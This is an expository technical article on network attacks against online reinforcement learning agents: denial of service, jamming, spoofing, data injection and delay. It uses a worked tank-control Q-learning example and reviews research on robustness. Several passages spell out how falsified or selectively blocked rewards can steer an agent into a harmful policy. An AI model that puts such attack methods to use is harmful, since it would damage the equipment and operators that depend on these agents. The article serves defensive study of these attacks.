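# Denial-of-service, jamming, spoofing and data-injection attacks on reinforcement learning agents that learn over a network

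## How a learning agent depends on its network link

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Engineers have applied it to robots, cars, power grids and communication networks. In such systems the agent may run on a computer some distance from the equipment it controls, so it receives sensor readings and sends commands over a radio link or a shared network. Someone with access to that link can block the messages, delay them or replace them with false ones.

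Any remote control system is vulnerable to attacks on its network link. A learning agent has a second weakness because it also uses the incoming messages as evidence of which actions are good and changes its behaviour to fit. This matters most for an online learner, which updates its policy (its rule for choosing actions) from feedback while operating, rather than from a stored dataset. Feedback means the observations and rewards the agent receives from its environment.

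### States, actions and the Q-learning update

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in the environment's current state s, the environment moves to a new state s′, and the agent receives a numerical reward r. The probability of reaching each new state depends only on the current state and action. A policy assigns an action to every state, and the agent looks for the policy with the largest total reward over time. Later rewards count for less in that total because the agent multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value.

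Q-learning, one of the most common algorithms, keeps a table with one number for each pair of state and action. This number, the Q-value, is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward that follows from taking the action in that state and acting well afterwards. After each step the agent corrects the entry for the pair it has just tried:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

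The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in the new state. The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, which is the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the old Q-value. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error the agent corrects in each update. Huang and Zhu (2020), in *Manipulating Reinforcement Learning*, write the same rule for costs, with a minimum in place of the maximum. They also give the classical step-size condition for the table to converge to the correct values. The step sizes must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite, but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. The agent must also keep trying every state-action pair, and the r and s′ it receives must be the true ones. An attacker on the network can break this last condition.

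In a small example, an agent controls a tank that slowly fills and has two levels, normal (N) and high (H). At each step the agent can wait or drain the tank. Draining costs 1 and always leaves the tank at the normal level. Waiting at the normal level costs 0, and the level then rises to high. Waiting at the high level costs 5, and the level stays high. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Next state | Q-value |
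|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | wait | 0 | H | −4.737 |
| N | drain | −1 | N | −5.263 |
| H | drain | −1 | N | −5.263 |
| H | wait | −5 | H | −9.737 |

The best policy is to wait in N and drain in H. The tank then alternates between the two levels, and the rewards run 0, −1, 0, −1, an average of −0.5 a step. The values of the two states under this policy, V(N) and V(H), are also the Q-values of the best actions. They satisfy V(N) = 0 + 0.9 V(H) and V(H) = −1 + 0.9 V(N). Substituting the first equation into the second gives V(H) = −1 + 0.81 V(H), so V(H) = −1/0.19 = −5.263 and V(N) = −4.737. The Q-values of the other two actions are −1 + 0.9 × (−4.737) = −5.263 for draining in N and −5 + 0.9 × (−5.263) = −9.737 for waiting in H.

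The right and wrong actions differ in value by 4.474 at the high level (H) but by only 0.526 at the normal level (N). An error of just over half a unit in one table entry is therefore enough to change the agent's action at the normal level, while changing it at the high level takes a much larger error.

### One step over the network

Suppose the tank stands at H and the agent has already learned the values above. The level sensor sends the observation "H". The agent compares its two entries for that state and sends the command "drain". The valve opens, the level falls, and the agent receives two messages: the reward, −1, and the new observation, "N". It computes −1 + 0.9 × (−4.737) = −5.263, which matches the value already in the table, so the temporal-difference error is zero and the table stays the same. Because this tank behaves so regularly, a trained agent has nothing left to learn as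 long as the link delivers messages unaltered. A nonzero error means that something has changed, but the agent can't tell from the error alone whether the cause is the tank or an attacker.

Observations, commands and rewards all crossed the network in that step, and each fails in a different way. *Reinforcement Learning for Feedback-Enabled Cyber Resilience* (Huang, Huang and Zhu, 2021), a survey of learning systems under attack, treats these signals as the three points where an attacker can reach the agent.

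The agent uses each observation in two consecutive updates, first as the new state s′ and then as the state s in which it acts. Losing one reading therefore damages both updates, and in between the agent has to choose a command without knowing the level.

The harm from a lost or altered command is harder to notice. If the agent sends "drain" and the command never reaches the valve, the tank stays high and the agent receives a reward of −5. As Huang and colleagues point out, the action performed then differs from the action chosen, and the recorded experience is corrupt even though every observation and reward in it is true. The agent records the −5 as the result of draining, when it was the result of waiting.

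Anyone assessing a system needs to know how the agent gets its reward, because this determines how an attacker can falsify it. Sometimes the equipment or a remote supervisor sends the reward as a separate message, which an attacker can change without changing the observations. In other systems the agent calculates the reward from its observations, so there is no separate reward channel to protect. Huang and Zhu give the example of a vehicle whose reward depends on its distance from a destination, as measured by satellite positioning. A false position signal would make that reward false too.

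### Why the damage can outlast the attack

A controller that does not learn follows a rule set by an engineer, in this case to wait in N and drain in H. It does not use rewards, so false ones have no effect on it. False level readings make it send wrong commands, and the tank may spend a costly period at the high level, but the controller sends the right command again as soon as it receives a true reading. Some fixed controllers average over past readings, so an error affects their commands for a little longer, but it does not change their rule.

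When an agent learns online, errors in its data change the rule it uses to choose actions. Suppose the agent in the tank example uses a step size of 0.1 and always takes the action with the higher Q-value. An attacker twice replaces the reward for waiting at the normal level (N), which is really 0, with −5, a value within the tank's real range of rewards. The first false reward lowers the Q-value of waiting in N from −4.737 to −5.237, still slightly above the −5.263 for draining. The second lowers it to −5.691, and the agent now prefers to drain in N. After the attacker leaves, the agent drains in N ten times in a row, receiving a reward of −1 each time instead of the usual average of −0.5, until the Q-value of draining falls below −5.691 and the agent prefers waiting again.

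That recovery depended on the size of the error. Draining in N forever is worth −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10, so the entry for draining can fall towards −10 but never below it. If the attacker pushes the entry for waiting below −10, an agent that always takes the higher value never waits in N again, and so never receives the true reward that would correct the entry. A single false reward of −60 would be enough, and the update rule would accept it even though the value is absurd for this tank. An agent that explores, meaning that it sometimes tries an action it rates as inferior, eventually recovers. A smaller step size limits the effect of each false message, but it slows the correction by true messages in about the same proportion.

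Huang and Zhu point out that when a learning method takes in data step by step, an attack can have an accumulating effect on later learning. The corrupted policy also determines which actions the agent tries next, and therefore what data it collects.

Huang and colleagues distinguish attacks by how the agent gets its data. Agents that learn in real time face denial of service, jamming, spoofing and data injection, as every networked system does, while agents that learn from stored batches face data poisoning. Poisoning also affects the policy the agent learns. An attacker who has the whole dataset can study it before choosing which entries to alter, whereas an attacker on a live link has to decide message by message, without knowing what the system will do next. Stored data helps the defender more, though, because there is time to inspect the records, discard suspect ones and retrain from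 a clean copy. An online learner has usually acted on a false message by the time anyone inspects the log. Training on stored data can also tolerate some delay because it starts only after collection has finished, whereas an online learner has to act while it waits for late data.

The distinction between attacking a live link and poisoning stored data is not strict. Many agents that use neural networks keep a buffer of recent steps and train on each one repeatedly, so one false message on the link can enter many updates, much as a poisoned record would.

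Huang and colleagues also classify attacks by phase. Attacks during training produce a bad policy, attacks during testing produce a wrong evaluation of the policy, and attacks during execution cause an immediate malfunction, as they do in control systems. An online learner trains while it executes, so a false observation can cause a wrong command immediately and also make the policy worse.

### What the agent receives in each kind of attack

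For someone securing a learning agent, the technique behind an attack matters less than what reaches the agent, so the common terms below are grouped by what the agent receives.

| Attack | What the agent receives | In the tank example |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service (DoS) | Nothing, whatever the technique | The level reading does not arrive |
| Jamming | Nothing, because interference drowns the radio signal | A wireless level sensor falls silent |
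| Spoofing | A signal from the attacker that passes for one from a genuine source | A false transmitter, posing as the sensor, reports N |
| False data injection | A message in which the attacker has changed or added values | The tank sends −1 and the agent reads −5 |
| Replay | A genuine message from an earlier time | An old "N" arrives while the tank stands at H |
| Delay | The right message, too late | The reward for draining arrives after the agent has gone on to wait |
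| Man-in-the-middle | Whatever the attacker passes on, since all messages go through the attacker | Any of the above, in any mixture |

When the attacker targets the commands sent to the tank, the agent gets accurate feedback on an action it did not choose.

The terms overlap. Jamming is denial of service on a radio link, and a man-in-the-middle attack describes a position on the network more than an effect. Huang and Zhu divide attacks on observations more coarsely, into denial of service, which withholds information, and integrity attacks, which modify it. The distinction matters in practice because message authentication, which lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone altered it, works against many false values but not against withheld messages. An agent that expects a reading every second can at least detect an outage, a period in which messages on a link do not arrive,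 although it may not be able to tell an attack from a broken cable.

The same contrast appears in satellite navigation. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), defines jamming as intentional interference that prevents receivers from locking on to satellite signals, and spoofing as broadcasting counterfeit signals that cause incorrect position, navigation and timing data. Flight crews usually notice jamming at once because their systems lose the signal. Spoofing is harder to detect, and the false position sometimes appears without any cockpit warning, according to the *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) by IATA, the airlines' trade association. The receiver may also miss it, according to Alnadaf's *Global Developments related to GNSS RFI* (2026), presented at a workshop of ICAO, the United Nations' civil aviation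 body.

Neither form of interference is rare. Six states around the Baltic Sea reported that jamming and spoofing disrupted nearly 123,000 flights between January and April 2025, and that more than 27% of flights in the region met with interference in April. GPS World's *123,000 flights disrupted by GNSS jamming* (2025) relays these figures, and ICAO records that its Council considered the six states' paper on 13 June 2025. Airliners are not online learners, so the figures measure how widely jamming and spoofing are used, not how often they are used against learning agents. Even so, the loss or falsification of a position signal is not a remote possibility for a drone or vehicle that learns from one.

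### What a threat description has to state

A claim that an agent is secure means little without a description of the attacker. Huang and Zhu say this description should include the attacker's objective, available actions, and information. For an agent that learns over a network, it helps to describe the actions in more detail by specifying which signals the attacker can reach and the limit on how much it can interfere with them.

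The description should start with the signals sent over the link, because they determine which part of the update can go wrong. An attacker who can block rewards but not commands poses a different problem from one who controls the whole link. The description should also specify each signal's direction and whether the attacker can only block it or also read and replace it.

Studies differ widely in how much they assume the attacker knows. At one extreme, the attacker knows the decision process, the learning algorithm and every state the system passes through. Huang and colleagues describe much of the early work on falsified rewards and altered environments as making this assumption. At the other extreme, the attacker can jam a radio channel but cannot read anything sent on it. A defence that works against the all-knowing attacker also works against attackers who know less but have the same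 access and limits. However, an attack that needs complete knowledge shows only what is possible in principle, and its success rate does not measure the risk to a real plant.

The corruption budget is the limit on how many messages an attacker can falsify, or by how much in total. In the models that Huang and colleagues review, the attacker may be able to change rewards only in certain states, or may have to keep the overall size of the change below a fixed bound. Proofs about how much falsification an attacker needs to change a learned policy all start from a measure of this kind. For attacks that block messages, the natural budget is a number or share of messages, and it should be stated together with how long a single outage can last. Losing fifty readings out of a thousand affects an agent that has to act throughout quite differently depending on whether the lost readings are scattered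 or consecutive.

Finally, attacks differ in their aim. Some attackers only want to degrade the agent's performance, and the damage is usually measured by regret, the reward lost over the whole run compared with the best policy. Steering the agent into learning a particular target policy is harder. An attacker may also want to crash the learning, so that the estimates never settle, or the equipment. Huang and Zhu mention self-driving vehicles in a convoy colliding after somebody manipulates their observations. An agent can be robust against one aim and fragile against another. In the tank example, an attacker who only wants to waste money can target the thin margin in N, while one who wants the level to stay high has to overcome the much wider margin in H.

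For the tank, a usable description might say that the attacker can block rewards but cannot read or alter them, does not know the learning algorithm, can block at most one reward in ten and never more than five in a row, and wants to lower the average reward. If any of these assumptions changes, the evidence needs to be re-examined.

### From networked control to learning agents

Control engineers encountered these problems before machine learning researchers did. Networked control theory studies feedback loops whose sensor readings and commands travel over imperfect links, including how many messages such a loop can lose before it becomes unstable. Huang and colleagues note that by 2021 the field had a substantial literature on attacks against sensors, actuators and the channels between them. In the classical setting, though, an engineer designs the controller in advance from a model of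 the plant, so a lost message worsens its performance somewhat but does not cause it to learn anything false.

Huang and colleagues surveyed research on the security of learning agents and found that most studies dealt with falsified rewards, and a few with attackers who alter the environment itself. Very few examined denial of service or jamming on any of the three signals, although Huang and colleagues call these the most common attacks on networked systems. Attacks on commands received almost as little study. Some researchers studied missing and noisy signals, but treated them as faults. A fault drops messages regardless of their content, while an attacker may be able to pick the messages whose loss does the most harm, so a method that copes with random loss may still fail under attack.

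The update rule may partly explain the imbalance. A false reward only changes the value of r, so existing theory applies with modest changes. When a reward never arrives, the rule has no value for r, and anyone analysing the result must first specify whether the agent skips the update, waits, or fills in some value.

Later surveys still focus mainly on altered content. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which covers publications from 2021 to 2025, classifies attacks by the type of perturbation and by its target: the environment, observations, rewards, actions or policies.

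Huang and colleagues left open when and where jamming does the most damage to a learning agent, how designers can make an algorithm less sensitive to missing observations, and whether an attacker could lead an agent to a target policy by jamming alone. The last question is the least obvious, because a jammer cannot send false values and can only choose which true ones reach the agent.

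## When observations are missing or out of date

When a reading fails to arrive, the agent still has to act, because sending no command also affects the equipment. Its software therefore needs a rule for missing readings. It can reuse the last value received (hold-last) or substitute a zero (zero-filling), ideally with a flag marking the reading as missing. It can also predict the current state from earlier readings and its own actions, or stop. The table compares these rules for the tank during a long outage of the level sensor. When every reading arrives, the tank averages −0.5 a step.

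| Rule | What it assumes | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Hold-last | The state has hardly changed since the last reading | −5 or −1, depending on the last reading |
| Zero-filling, no flag | Zero is a harmless value | −5 if zero stands for N, −1 if it stands for H |
| Zero-filling with a flag, no memory | One response suits every state behind the gap | −0.95 at best |
| Prediction from the last action | The agent knows how the tank responds, and its commands arrive | −0.5 |
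| Stopping | The equipment has a safe resting position | −5 with the valve shut, −1 with it open |

### Reusing the last reading

Hold-last works when the state changes slowly compared with the length of the outage. It works poorly for the tank, whose level changes at every step under the best policy. Suppose the agent follows the fixed policy (wait in N, drain in H) and the last reading to arrive is N. The agent waits and the tank rises to H, but the reading of H is lost. The agent still acts on N, so it keeps waiting and incurs a penalty of 5 a step until the readings return. If the last reading is H, the agent drains the tank to N and then keeps draining it, with a penalty of 1 a step. Shifting the start of the outage by one step therefore changes the penalty per step by a factor of five.

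The harm lasts longer if rewards still arrive and the agent keeps learning. Suppose the learner from the earlier example, with a step size of 0.1, loses three readings in a row just after reading N. It waits and, because the next reading is missing, records that the tank stayed at N, when the tank is now at H. This error raises the Q-value of waiting in N from −4.737 to −4.689. The agent waits twice more and receives −5 each time, which lowers that Q-value to −5.143 and then to −5.591. The Q-value of draining in N is −5.263, so the agent drains on the third step without a reading. When the readings return, the tank is back at N, and the agent drains it seven more times before the Q-value of draining falls below −5.591 and it tries waiting again.

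Every reward in that example was genuine, but the agent recorded the overflow penalty for waiting in H as a penalty for waiting in N. The effect was much as if an attacker had falsified two rewards. An agent can avoid this error by skipping the update whenever the state before or after its action is missing, although it then learns nothing during the outage. For an online learner, how to choose actions and whether to update during a gap are separate decisions, and a security review should cover both.

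### Zero-filling and the missing-value flag

Zero is usually a valid observation. If the tank's software codes N as 0 and H as 1, zero-filling gives the agent a normal reading throughout the outage, whatever the last genuine reading was, so the agent waits while the tank overflows.

In *Median Temporal Ensembling*, Jiang (2026) compared blank and frozen camera images on a simulated robot arm that moves a can into a bin. The arm's policy had learned by imitating demonstrations and was fixed during the test. Blank frames, which a driver produces if it fills in zeros after a timeout, lowered the success rate from 1.00 to 0.510 when they affected two in every seven of the policy's queries. Freezing the image for a whole burst lowered it by at most 0.08, probably because the scene changes little during a short burst. The old image is then still nearly right, while a black image resembles nothing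 in the demonstrations. The comparison covers only one task and brief gaps, so it does not support holding the last value during long outages.

The policy predicts several steps ahead at each query, so several predictions overlap at each moment, and the usual software averages them. As a partial remedy, Jiang also tried taking their median, which raised the success rate under blank frames from 0.510 to 0.690. The median helped much less when three queries in seven were blank (0.120 to 0.185), and when four were blank, both the average and the median failed every time. A blinded policy often proposes a wrong action that still lies within the range of the good predictions, and the median cannot reject such an action.

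A flag gives the agent a way to tell a missing value from a real zero. In a Q-table, it amounts to a third row, "?", beside N and H. The agent can then learn a separate response to gaps, but without memory it has to respond in the same way to every gap. Suppose it never sees the level and waits with probability p at every step. The tank is at H exactly when the previous action was to wait, so the probability of being at H is also p. The agent drains with probability 1 − p, at a cost of 1, and waits at H with probability p², at a cost of 5. Its average reward is

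−(1 − p) − 5p²

which is highest at p = 0.1, where it equals −0.95. Q-learning would not find this policy, because it settles on one action per row, and the better single action is to drain every time, for −1. Choosing at random between the two actions, another common fallback, averages −1.75.

*Missing Data Multiple Imputation for Tabular Q-Learning in Online RL* (Chasalow, Wu and Murphy, 2025) compared several of these rules on an online learner that still received its rewards. The agent crosses an 8 × 8 grid, with a reward of 100 for reaching the goal, −1 for an ordinary step and −10 for stepping into water. Its state consists of two coordinates and a colour that warns of danger, any of which can be missing. When losses were random and rare, all the rules did about equally well. At higher rates, reusing the last complete reading reduced total reward only slightly, but the agent took longer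 paths and spent substantially more steps in the water, and most of that harm was not apparent from average reward.

Treating "missing" as a separate state worked less well as losses increased, then improved at the highest loss rates. Chasalow and colleagues suspect that the extra states slow learning at first, while at very high loss rates only a few distinct states remain to be learned. The method did best when readings vanished only in one foggy corner of the grid, because a missing reading was then good evidence that the agent was in that corner.

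An attacker can exploit that kind of learning. Suppose an unreliable sensor normally drops readings only when the tank is at N. The agent learns that "?" means N and that it should wait. If an attacker later blocks readings at H, the agent waits there too and incurs a penalty of 5 for each gap. Statisticians call data "not missing at random" when the chance of losing a value depends on the value itself, and regard this as the hardest case. An attacker who chooses which messages to block based on their content creates this case deliberately, and can change the pattern after the agent has learned it.

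### Predicting the state from past actions

In the tank, the level is always N after draining and H after waiting, so an agent that remembers its last action can alternate between waiting and draining without any readings and earn the full −0.5. This works only if its commands get through. If a "drain" command is lost while the tank is at H, the agent predicts N, waits, and is penalized for two overflows instead of one.

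The tank is an unusually easy case because any command that arrives corrects the prediction. In most equipment, small errors carry over from one step to the next. The Kalman filter, a standard method in control theory, tracks a state by combining a model's prediction with each new noisy reading. If readings arrive independently with a fixed probability, the filter's error grows without limit when that probability is below a critical value. Mo and Sinopoli (2010) computed the exact critical value for a broad class of linear systems in *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*.

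The threshold is easiest to derive for a single tracked quantity whose error grows by a factor a at every step without a reading. If each reading arrives with probability p, the expected squared error is multiplied by about (1 − p)a² at each step, so it stays bounded only if p is above the threshold 1 − 1/a². With a = 1.5, more than five readings in nine must arrive. If a is below 1, errors shrink by themselves and stay bounded through any outage. An attacker can do damage even when the average arrival rate is above the threshold. With a = 1.5, blocking ten readings in a row multiplies the error by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, however many readings arrive at other times.

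An agent without a reliable model can learn to predict missing observations. Chasalow and colleagues' agent counts how often each state has followed each action, then draws a plausible value for whatever is missing. With one guess at a time, this method beat the simpler rules until each part of the state was missing about 40% of the time. It then failed badly, and they suspect that wrong guesses fed into later ones. Running ten guesses in parallel, each with a tenth of the usual weight in the Q-learning update, gave the best results under random loss. Counting guesses as data was risky in the fog, because the agent kept guessing that it was outside the fog and then treated those guesses as evidence. Chasalow and colleagues call the findings preliminary; they averaged five runs and picked the best settings for each method.

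Larger systems use neural networks with an internal memory that they update at every step. In *MEMBOT*, Noronha and Liang (2025) trained such a network on ten simulated manipulation tasks and replaced randomly chosen observations with zeros. With half the observations missing, the network kept 65–80% of its peak performance, while the baselines kept 10–30%. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) tests a similar memory-based model for cooperating agents by setting one agent's audio input to zero on half the steps. Task success fell from 91.4% to 85.2%, while a version that simply joined the inputs together dropped to 30.9%.

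The gap between these results is large enough that memory is the first thing to look for in an agent that must cope with lost readings. However, both experiments dropped inputs at random, and a network trained on scattered losses gets little training on long outages. Memory can also help against false readings. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (2026) argues that an agent may detect and exploit patterns in an adversary's past behaviour.

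### Stopping

Whether stopping is safe depends on the position in which the equipment comes to rest. A tank with its valve shut overflows, so its fallback has to be an open valve, which carries a penalty of 1 per step. A drone has no penalty-free equivalent of standing still. Chasalow and colleagues let their agent stay in place and found no consistent benefit. They point out that staying put can gather information without being safe or rewarding.

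Stopping at every gap also gives a jammer an easy way to shut down the plant. If the threat model includes an attacker who wants to halt production, it is better to predict the missing observations during short gaps and stop only when an outage lasts longer than the predictions have been tested for. That limit should depend on how quickly the equipment's state changes, since a slowly filling tank can tolerate a much longer gap than a fast vehicle.

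### Delayed observations

An observation can also arrive intact but late. With a constant delay of d steps, the agent at time t receives the state from time t − d, so a policy that treats that state as current is acting on old information. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) groups such delays with dropped packets and sensors that report at different times.

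A one-step delay is enough to do serious damage in the tank example. The fixed policy waits at N, and the tank rises to H. The agent then receives the old reading, N, and waits again, for a reward of −5. Next it receives H and drains, which is correct, but the following reading is still H, so the agent drains a second time. The rewards repeat as 0, −5, −1, −1, which averages −1.75 per step. Every reading was correct when it was taken, so an integrity check that ignores time stamps would pass them all.

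The agent can recover by combining the last observed state with the d actions it has taken since. These contain everything the agent can know about the present, so they form an "augmented state" that again satisfies the Markov condition. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces this construction to Bertsekas (1987) for delayed commands and Altman and Nain (1992) for delayed observations. According to *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022), Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht showed in 2003 that the two kinds of delay are equivalent when the delay is constant, so one method covers both.

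With S states, A actions and a delay of d steps, the agent has S × Aᵈ augmented states, so the number grows exponentially with the delay. The tank has 4 augmented states at a delay of one step and 2,048 at ten. A problem with 20 states and 5 actions has 12,500 at a delay of only four. A plain Q-table needs separate entries for each augmented state, so the agent needs far more experience to fill the table. The tank doesn't need most of those entries, because only the last action matters, but a general-purpose learner doesn't have that information in advance.

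Most of this work also assumes that the delay is constant and known to the agent, as *Boosting Reinforcement Learning with Strongly Delayed Feedback Through Auxiliary Short Delays* (2024) notes of the existing literature, but an attacker who holds up messages can vary the delay. Methods for random delays relax this assumption only partly. *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays* (2025) sets a maximum delay and has the agent use states in their original order. An attacker can delay messages beyond this maximum or change their order. Authenticated time stamps and sequence numbers at least let the agent detect late or reordered messages.

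The drawback of designing for the longest delay is that the agent plans for the worst case even when messages arrive promptly. *Adaptive Reinforcement Learning for Unobservable Random Delays* (2025) describes an agent that sends a table of possible future actions, covering a range of delays, rather than a single command. The method did significantly better than earlier ones on simulated locomotion tasks, including tests with delays measured on real systems. It also handles lost command packets, but only within the range the table covers.

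### What theory guarantees when losses are random

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2023) proved that an agent can, under certain conditions, learn efficiently even with an unreliable view of the state. Their agent learns over K episodes of L steps each, in an environment with S states and A actions. They measure regret against the best policy that faces the same delays or losses, which may do much worse than a policy with a perfect view.

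In their delay model, the state and reward from each step arrive together, in order, after a random delay. The agent receives anything still outstanding at the end of the episode. Apart from constants, logarithms and terms that matter only early on, the regret is at most

min(L, D)^(5/2) × √(L³SAK)

where D is one more than the longest delay. The bound grows with the square root of K, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. It also depends on S and A only as in ordinary reinforcement learning, without the exponential factor Aᵈ, because the agent can estimate one-step transitions of the original system and assemble the augmented ones from them.

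The regret bound limits how much experience the agent needs, but not how long it takes to compute a good policy. Chen and colleagues cite a 2007 proof by Walsh and colleagues that planning under a constant delay is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case in a reasonable time.

The second model has permanent losses. At each step the channel delivers the state and reward together with probability at least λ, or loses both, independently of what happens in the environment, and the agent is told of each loss. The main term in the regret is then

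⌈1/(−log(1 − λ²))⌉ × √(L³S²AK)

where the brackets mean rounding up. The square of λ appears because the agent needs two consecutive observations to learn a transition. The leading factor is 1 when 90% of observations arrive, 4 when half do and 100 when one in ten does. Random loss therefore slows learning without preventing it. Chen and colleagues also prove a bound with a better dependence on S, but only if the delivery rate is somewhat above 1 − 1/A, which is 80% for an agent with five actions.

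An attacker can break most of the conditions in the second model. Jamming a long run of messages violates independence between steps, and a complete outage reduces λ to zero, which makes the bound infinite. Blocking readings only when the tank is at H violates independence from the environment. If the attacker blocks observations but lets rewards through, the two are no longer lost together, and a learner that does not account for this can make the misattribution described for hold-last.

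The agent may also not be told that observations are missing. Some sensors save power by transmitting only when a value changes, so the agent cannot tell a jammed sensor from one whose value is steady. *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition* (2025) covers a related case, in which noise corrupts some of an agent's sensors without warning and the agent has to reject bad input by measuring how surprising it is. At least one sensor always kept working in those tests, which would not be the case if an attacker controlled the whole link.

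The delay model's assumptions are harder for an attacker to violate because they let the delay depend on the current state and action. The theorem therefore covers an attacker who always delays the "H" reading by two steps, but not one who changes tactics from one episode to the next. It also does not apply directly to a plant that runs continuously, because there is no end of episode at which the missing data arrive.

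Chen and colleagues construct a problem with two states and two actions in which a delay of d steps does not reduce the agent's reward. If the delay is d + 1 steps, the agent must guess when it reaches the only step that gives a reward, and it is wrong half the time. A system that passes a test at one delay may therefore fail when the delay is one step longer, so the test should continue past the longest delay that the attacker can impose.

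### When the attacker chooses what to hide

In the tank example, the damage depends on which messages are lost. Suppose a third of all readings are lost and the agent uses hold-last with its fixed policy. If the losses are random, the agent averages −1.33 a step. If an attacker blocks only the first reading after the tank has risen to H, the rewards repeat as 0, −5, −1 and the average is −2. If the attacker instead blocks only the first reading after the tank has fallen to N, the average is −0.67. A test that drops a third of the messages at random therefore underestimates the damage from an attacker who blocks the readings at H, although both stay within the same corruption budget. An agent that remembers its last action averages −0.5 in all three cases.

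Control engineers have studied the timing of jamming attacks for years. *Optimal Denial-of-Service Attacks Against Status Updating* (2024) studies an attacker with limited energy and reviews earlier work that calculated the most harmful jamming schedules for an attacker who can block only a certain share of messages. These results concern estimators and controllers with a fixed design.

For reinforcement learning, the most direct study is by Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *ADMISSABLE*, who let an adversary remove part of the observation instead of the whole message. They argue that an attacker who disables a few well-chosen sensors may be at least as realistic as the usual model, in which the attacker changes every value by a tiny amount. The agent looks for the policy π that does best when the adversary hides the worst possible set of features u:

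max over π of min over u of V(π, u)

Here V is the expected total reward from the starting state, and the adversary may hide at most k features. In the experiments k is 1.

At first, each training episode hides one feature, chosen uniformly at random. Every 5,000 steps, the program runs test episodes with each feature hidden in turn and records the average return. It then makes the probability of hiding each feature roughly inversely proportional to that return. If a robot gets a return of 100 without one joint sensor and 1,000 without another, the first is now hidden about ten times as often. Stahlhofen and colleagues did not always hide the worst feature, because the agent might then lose its ability to perform without the others. The network receives zeros for the hidden feature and a flag for each input that shows whether it is missing.

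The tests used three simulated robots, Hopper, Walker and Ant, which have to move forward without falling. Their observations contain 11, 17 and 105 numbers respectively. For comparison, other agents were trained with features hidden uniformly at random. Performance was measured as the return after losing the one feature whose loss did the most damage, averaged over five training runs. Adaptive training did better on all three robots, and its advantage grew with the number of inputs. On Ant, the agents trained with random hiding did very badly without their most important feature.

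A plausible reason is that random masking hides each of Ant's 105 inputs in fewer than 1% of episodes, so the agent gets little practice without the input it depends on most. An average over all inputs would hardly show the weakness, because 104 of the 105 cases could look fine. Testers should therefore remove each input in turn and report the worst result.

The study hides only one feature, and for the whole episode, so the results do not cover an attacker who removes two sensors that back each other up, or who switches between them. Extending the method to larger sets of hidden features would take many more test episodes, because every possible set has to be tested. Ant, for example, has 105 single features but 5,460 pairs. The agents also trained in simulation, where falling over does no damage, while an online learner would have to gain the same experience on real equipment.

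*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a related idea to teams. The adversary hides a limited number of inputs from each attacked agent, choosing those that carry information about another group of agents. When the limit was too high, the agents saw so little that training no longer produced robust policies. An adversary used for training therefore needs a limit close to the one in the threat description, because a much stronger adversary can leave the agent worse prepared.

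Stahlhofen and colleagues' adversary chooses which sensor to remove, but not when. Timing matters most for an online learner, because a missing observation at the wrong moment can make it record a genuine penalty in the wrong table entry. Experiments that hide a sensor for the whole episode cannot show which moments cause this error.

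## When rewards are blocked or delayed

An agent needs the latest observation, but not the latest reward, to choose its next command. When an attacker blocks rewards, the equipment therefore runs normally at first, and the harm comes later, through the agent's learning updates. The agent's software can handle each missing reward with zero-filling or hold-last, as it can for observations. It can also discard the step, estimate the reward from earlier ones, or record it as unknown and plan around the gap.

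### The tank with its overflow penalty blocked

Suppose an attacker blocks only the reward messages sent when the agent waits at the high level (H). Every message that reaches the agent is true. The agent explores occasionally. The table shows the result of each rule if the blocking never stops, ignoring any reward lost to exploration.

| Rule for the missing reward | Q-value of waiting in H | Action in H | Real average reward per step |
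|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-filling | 0 | Wait | −5 |
| Hold-last | 0 | Wait | −5 |
| Discarding the step, Q-values start at 0 | 0 | Wait | −5 |
| Discarding the step, Q-values start at −50 | −50 | Drain | −0.5 |
| Estimating from an earlier genuine penalty | −9.737 | Drain | −0.5 |
| Assuming the worst possible reward | −9.737 | Drain | −0.5 |

With zero-filling, the agent records a reward of 0 for waiting in H, and the tank stays at H. The Q-value of waiting there satisfies Q = 0 + 0.9Q, so it is 0. Waiting in N also has a Q-value of 0, and draining has a Q-value of −1 in both states, so the agent lets the tank fill and then waits indefinitely. It values waiting in H at 0, but the real reward is −5 a step, a discounted total of −5/(1 − 0.9) = −50.

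The average reward in the agent's log would rise from −0.5 to 0 as the tank starts to overflow, which would look like an improvement. An operator who tracks only the logged rewards would miss the attack. Counting the missing rewards for each state-action pair would reveal it, because they all belong to one pair.

An agent that has already learned the correct values is still vulnerable if it explores. With a step size of 0.1, each blocked wait in H moves the Q-value of waiting a tenth of the way from its current value towards 0 + 0.9 × (−5.263) = −4.737. After 22 such waits, it has risen from −9.737 to −5.229, just above the −5.263 for draining, and from then on the agent waits in H by choice. If the agent explores by waiting on one in ten visits to H, this takes roughly 440 steps. The attacker overcomes the wide margin at H without sending any false values. An agent that never explored would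 never wait in H, so the attacker would have no penalty to block.

Huang and colleagues left open whether jamming alone can lead an agent to a target policy. It can if the agent zero-fills its missing rewards and the attacker can tell when the tank is overflowing and block nearly all the penalties. The agent then averages the −5s that arrive with the zeros that replace the rest, and waiting in H looks better than draining only if that average is above −0.526. Blocking 90% of the penalties raises the average to −0.5, which is enough, but blocking 80% raises it only to −1.

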